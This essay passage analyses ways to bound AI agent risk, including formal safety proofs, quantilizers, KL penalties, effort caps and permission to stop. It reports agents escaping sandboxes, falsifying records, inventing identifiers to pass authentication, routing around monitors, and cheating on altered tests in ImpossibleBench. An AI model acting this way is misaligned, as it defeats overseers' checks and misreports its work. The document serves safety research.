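*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for advanced AI in general. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure.

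"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" first describes the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also notes that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. It grades verifiers from level 0, which provides no guarantee, to level 10, which provides a proof short enough for people to check, and argues that strong guarantees require at least level 8. Even the most thorough testing falls below level 8 unless it comes with a measure of how much remains untested.

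Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even small language models are far too large for verification tools. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, answers in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that nobody has to verify the model, because the AI submits each action with a proof that the action meets the specification, and a simple gatekeeper checks the proof. This answer is convincing, since the monitors of 2026 also treat the agent as a black box.

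Hatfield-Dodds's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. For example, one proposal covers machines that make DNA, and proving a sequence harmless to people would require far more biology than anyone knows. Omohundro replies that the proposal never required such a proof. A safety board would list the allowed sequences, and engineers would prove only that the machine refuses all others. That design is sensible, but it relies entirely on the board to decide which sequences are harmless.

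*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact. A proof can rely on a model that says only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, as long as that is true. The tank's shield similarly relied on an assumed inflow of between 1 and 2 litres a second. Useful limits on what people will do are much harder to find. If a model allowed for everything an employee might do after reading an email, the agent probably couldn't send the email.

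One critic in the same discussion calls the programme "vaporware" and complains that its advocates cite well-understood, closed settings when asked whether it is feasible, but powerful general AI when asked why it matters. The 2026 systems weaken the "vaporware" charge, since they run on current models and come with checked proofs. The second complaint largely stands, because those proofs concern file access, orders and reservations. Making proofs easier to produce will not be enough to extend them to powerful general AI, since the main difficulty now is deciding what to prove and describing the world accurately enough to prove it.

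Omohundro also argues that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI is likely to find every vulnerability. This is the strong reading of the claim about search, which the evidence from software, graders and neural networks did not support. The weak reading is enough to justify a proof where the harm is serious and easy to define, such as cancelling other people's reservations.

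### Why search makes a false assumption worse

Every proof rests on assumptions. Palumbo and colleagues assume that every relevant action passes through their monitor and that the facts it receives are accurate. Tether also relies on the operating system and the sandbox. Its guarantee excludes attacks that break out of them, and OpenAI's agents broke out of their own sandbox in July.

Rules that depend on history need a trustworthy record of it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that such rules can rely on records an attacker can write to. Some of the July agents were already experimenting with falsified records. Sankar and colleagues reduce this risk by taking facts from the company's own database and ignoring any claim in the agent's messages that the customer has agreed.

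Dalrymple and colleagues suggest accounting for uncertainty about the world model by bounding the probability that it is wrong at each step. If that probability is at most ε, a policy that is provably safe in the model stays safe over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, the policy stays safe over 1,000 steps with a probability of at least about 99.9%.

That calculation is valid only if ε holds for the actions this agent will take. If the model is wrong about one rare command, and that command helps the agent finish its task, the agent may choose it whenever it can. The model's error rate could then be close to 1, although it was one in a million in ordinary use.

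When an agent searches through many plans, a proof can also reduce the risk by much less than the share of harmful routes it rules out. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful routes, each accounting for one in a million of the plans the agent generates, and all of them score higher than any harmless plan. A proof rules out 999 of them but fails to rule out the last because it relies on a false assumption. If the agent carries out the first plan it generates, the risk of a harmful choice falls a thousandfold, from 0.1% to 0.0001%. If it compares a million plans and picks the highest-scoring one, the risk falls only from near certainty to 63%.

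Agents look for other routes when they are blocked. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks and found other unsafe paths after a monitor had blocked the direct ones. Stronger agents also need more accurate specifications because of Goodhart's law, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out.

Engineers can search for false assumptions before the agent does. Sistla and colleagues had another AI agent attack Tether on ten tasks, then fixed the gaps it exposed. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether. Each task allowed at most 15 rounds, so a test had at most 150. Even if all 150 rounds were independent and failed, they would rule out only success rates above about 2% per round. The researchers also discarded any action outside what Tether claims to cover, so the test could not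 reveal flaws in the assumptions about the operating system or the sandbox.

Another precaution is to check the proof's assumptions while the agent runs. The guarantee depends on those assumptions, so monitoring is useful for showing when they no longer hold, although a critic of Guaranteed Safe AI says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. If a proof assumes that a sandbox has no route to the internet, a single outside connection shows that the proof no longer applies. The system can then stop the agent or hand its work to a simpler backup, provided that the alarm triggers this automatically or the people who receive it act in time.

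## Limiting how hard the agent searches

A safety proof requires developers to define the harmful actions and block them. When they can't, they can weaken the search so that the agent rarely finds or picks a harmful action. The aim is a compromise between running the first idea and searching for the best one, ideally with a known limit on how much risk the search adds.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a design with such a ceiling. It starts from a base policy that people trust, such as a model of how humans would do the task. It ranks the base policy's actions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by how often the base policy would take it. If q is 100%, the agent imitates the base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer. MIRI's *New paper*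 (2015) presents the idea as a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting a plan that is good enough.

The ceiling follows from the definition. Let D(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of q under the base policy, so dividing each by q makes them sum to 1. Every other action gets zero, and an action on the boundary gets something in between. Q(a) is therefore never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that an action does, and is never negative, then

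Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. If q is 1% and the base policy causes a certain harm once in a million tasks, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 10,000. This bound holds for any score, even one that rewards the harm.

Best-of-100 sampling can make an action at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy, the same ceiling as a quantilizer with q at 1%. But its choice lands on average at the 99th percentile of the base policy's actions, while the quantilizer's averages 99.5. MIRI reports that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this limit. A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* describes building a quantilizer from a language model by estimating the score that marks the top 1% of outputs, then sampling until an output exceeds it, which takes about 100 samples.

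The condition that harm is never negative matters. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers side effects that the score omits and that can be extremely good or extremely bad. Rare windfalls might then offset rare disasters, making the base policy's average look fine. The top 1% could still contain the disasters without the windfalls, so only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

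### An unsafe base policy

If the base policy causes harm once in 100 tasks, a q of 1% caps the chance of harm at 100%, which is no protection. Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. They also caution that lowering q may seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

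One candidate is a language model that imitates people. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking a model to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task, but the model may write as someone who only believes they are good. Selecting rarer outputs adds the risk that the model will imitate something other than a human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a capable biologist.

Even a good imitator can be less safe than the person it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that an imitator in an unfamiliar situation has to stay uncertain, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take. Suppose a careful employee would delete a client's records one time in a billion, but the imitator gives that action a probability of one in 1,000. With q at 1%, the ceiling on the agent's chance of deleting the records is 10% instead of one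 in ten million.

### Compounding over many steps

The ceiling applies to each choice separately. In the six-step exploit described earlier, the base policy gets each step right one time in ten. A quantilizer with q at 10% that chooses among complete plans carries out the exploit at most once in 100,000 tasks. If it chooses each step separately, and the right step always ranks in the top tenth, it completes the exploit every time. Each choice stays within the ceiling by making the right step only ten times more likely, but over six steps these increases multiply to a factor of a million.

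The remedy is to apply the limit to the whole course of action. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* does this for policies that choose an action in every state, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the calculation is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The algorithm needs a finite model of the agent's surroundings, which is hard to write down for a real computer network.

An agent could also get around the limit by building another agent that maximizes. Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for a quantilizer to limit its successor in the same way. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid delegating to a maximizer if the base policy rarely does so. This reply is sound if the base policy hardly ever builds agents, but weak if its ordinary work includes writing and launching them.

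### Lost performance

A quantilizer restricts useful rare actions as much as harmful ones. Suppose a task needs a plan that the base policy produces once in a million attempts. To have a one-in-ten chance of choosing it, the agent needs a q of one in 100,000 or less, which also lets a one-in-a-million harm occur up to one time in ten. Each extra bit of optimization also doubles the sampling required. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a larger model with longer training would probably be more competitive. Training a model to quantilize might avoid the repeated sampling, but someone replying in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls that an open problem.

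Carey tested quantilizers on three games with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to stay up and travel far. Agents that maximized the score exploited the flaws in all three games, and the hopping robot leaned forward and fell. Quantilizers trained on the highest-scoring human attempts did better than the maximizers in all three games. Compared with agents that imitated all the human attempts, quantilizers did substantially better only with the hopping robot, at a q of 1%, and somewhat worse in the other two games.

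### The divergence penalty

Developers already limit optimization in training, though by a different method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict people's judgements, then train a language model to raise the reward model's score, U. To keep the language model near outputs for which the score is reliable, they subtract a penalty and maximize

average U − β × KL(new policy ‖ base policy),

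where β sets the price of divergence. The ideal solution multiplies each output's base probability by exp(U/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty with weight β sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an output can become than it was under the base policy. Suppose ordinary outputs all score 0 and the base policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs. If the exploit scores 7β, the ideal policy produces it about once in 900 outputs. If it scores 14β, the ideal policy produces it about 55% of the time. A quantilizer with q at 1% produces it at most once in 10,000 outputs in both cases.

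### Catastrophic Goodhart

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. However high the target score and however small the allowed divergence, some policy reaches that score without exceeding that divergence.

For example, suppose the base policy's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³. A new policy behaves the same way, except that it raises the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. This adds at least 10 to the average score, with a divergence from the base policy of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of scoring above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, the true value hardly improves, because the new policy otherwise behaves like the base policy.

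With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small rise in the average score. If the errors are also independent of the true value, weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit, and so can stricter selection.

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues accept that training may not find them. They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models. Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so they ran an optimizer that altered text to raise the score of one model, Starling 7B-alpha. A policy that produced the optimizer's best text 1% of the time would need a KL divergence of more than 13 nats and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is evidence against an exploit that raises this model's score a lot with little divergence, although the optimizer could try only a tiny share of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

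Other researchers had nevertheless seen heavy optimization against reward models lead to worse answers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in those models depend on the true value, a case their reassuring theorem excludes. Developers could rule out heavy tails by capping the score, but a stock-trading agent might then get the same reward for a huge loss as for an even larger one. Even with light tails, a rare harm can become far more common at a small divergence.

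### Other penalties and better scores

Later work has tried penalties that respond more strongly to large increases in probability, such as Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order. Near order 1 it matches the KL divergence, and at infinite order it depends only on the largest increase, the quantity a quantilizer limits. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* proves that a fixed Rényi budget keeps the reward finite for a class of heavy-tailed scores. In its experiments, which included attacks on the score, higher orders kept the learned score better aligned with the true one than the KL penalty did. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for the KL penalty under light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case open.

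A better reward model can reduce the need for a KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to give lower scores to outputs it might otherwise overrate. The KL penalty clearly helped with the ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with the pessimistic one.

Heavy tails are impossible when a checker only passes or fails each answer, but the checker can still accept wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that no method relying only on the model and the checker, including a divergence penalty, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. If the checker accepted one right answer and one wrong one, the training record would be the same if their correctness were reversed. Auditing some of the accepted answers to see whether they are right provides the missing information. In a test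 on a language model, a correction based on audits reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

### Caps on effort

Giving the agent fewer tries is a simpler limit, and it works best against long exploits. An agent that gets feedback after every try but must stop after 20 has only about a 1% chance of finishing the six-step exploit. If the honest route also has six steps and the agent gets each one right half the time, it still finishes within 20 tries 98% of the time. A cap therefore rarely prevents the agent from finishing honest work that is much easier than the exploit. When honest work is harder, the agent will often run out of tries, and it needs an acceptable way to report that.

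Caps on search do little against an exploit that takes one command. If agents can share discoveries, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the caps also have to cover the whole group.

### Impossible tasks and permission to stop

Removing impossible tasks takes away one of the main reasons for agents to abandon honest methods. But developers can be sure a task is solvable only if they have a solution, and users' tasks usually come without one. Agents therefore also need permission to stop without solving the task.

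In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how much that permission helps. They altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in the other they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agents to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any agent that passed had cheated.

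On 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one answer was changed and 54% of the time when tests conflicted. On 103 smaller problems from LiveCodeBench, it cheated 2.9% of the time when one answer was changed. In one case, it wrote an object that counted as equal to any string, so two contradictory tests both passed. The table shows how several changes affected cheating on the versions with conflicting tests.

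| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop and explain if a test is wrong | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a human | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a human | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |
| One submission instead of several | Average across models, SWE-bench | 38% | 33% |

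The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These models date from 2025, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Agents also have to recognise that a task is impossible before they can report it, which is easier with contradictory tests than with a missing file or a broken network connection.

### Whether developers would accept the limits

The main objection is that persistence makes agents useful, so developers will not give it up. Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions raised the success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are impossible. Limiting it to one submission would prevent two or three cases of cheating, but the agent would solve nearly 30 fewer tasks, so few developers would accept the limit.

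The objection has less force against permission to stop, since an agent can give up on tasks it can't solve and keep trying on the others. If GPT-5's rates applied, the option to stop would prevent about 22 cheats on the same 50 tasks, and Zhong and colleagues describe the loss on ordinary tasks as relatively small. The strict instructions made no statistically significant difference to ordinary performance.

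Developers can also reserve the costlier limits for work where a rare failure would be expensive. Suppose extra search raises the chance of completing a $100 task by three percentage points, which is worth $3, but also raises the chance of a serious accident from one in a million to one in 10,000. The extra search is worthwhile if an accident would cost less than about $30,000, as in a disposable test environment, but not if it could cost a million dollars, as on a live payroll system.

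This reply assumes that developers know which tasks are dangerous, but the name of a task is a poor guide. An OpenAI agent tried to break into a package server while filling in a spreadsheet. Developers can judge the danger better by what the agent can reach. An agent in a well-isolated environment can search hard, while one with network access and working credentials needs a tighter limit. Developers may still set that limit too loosely, because a tight limit means they get less work done, while much of the harm from a loose one falls on strangers. The owner of a system can also limit how many commands each account may send.
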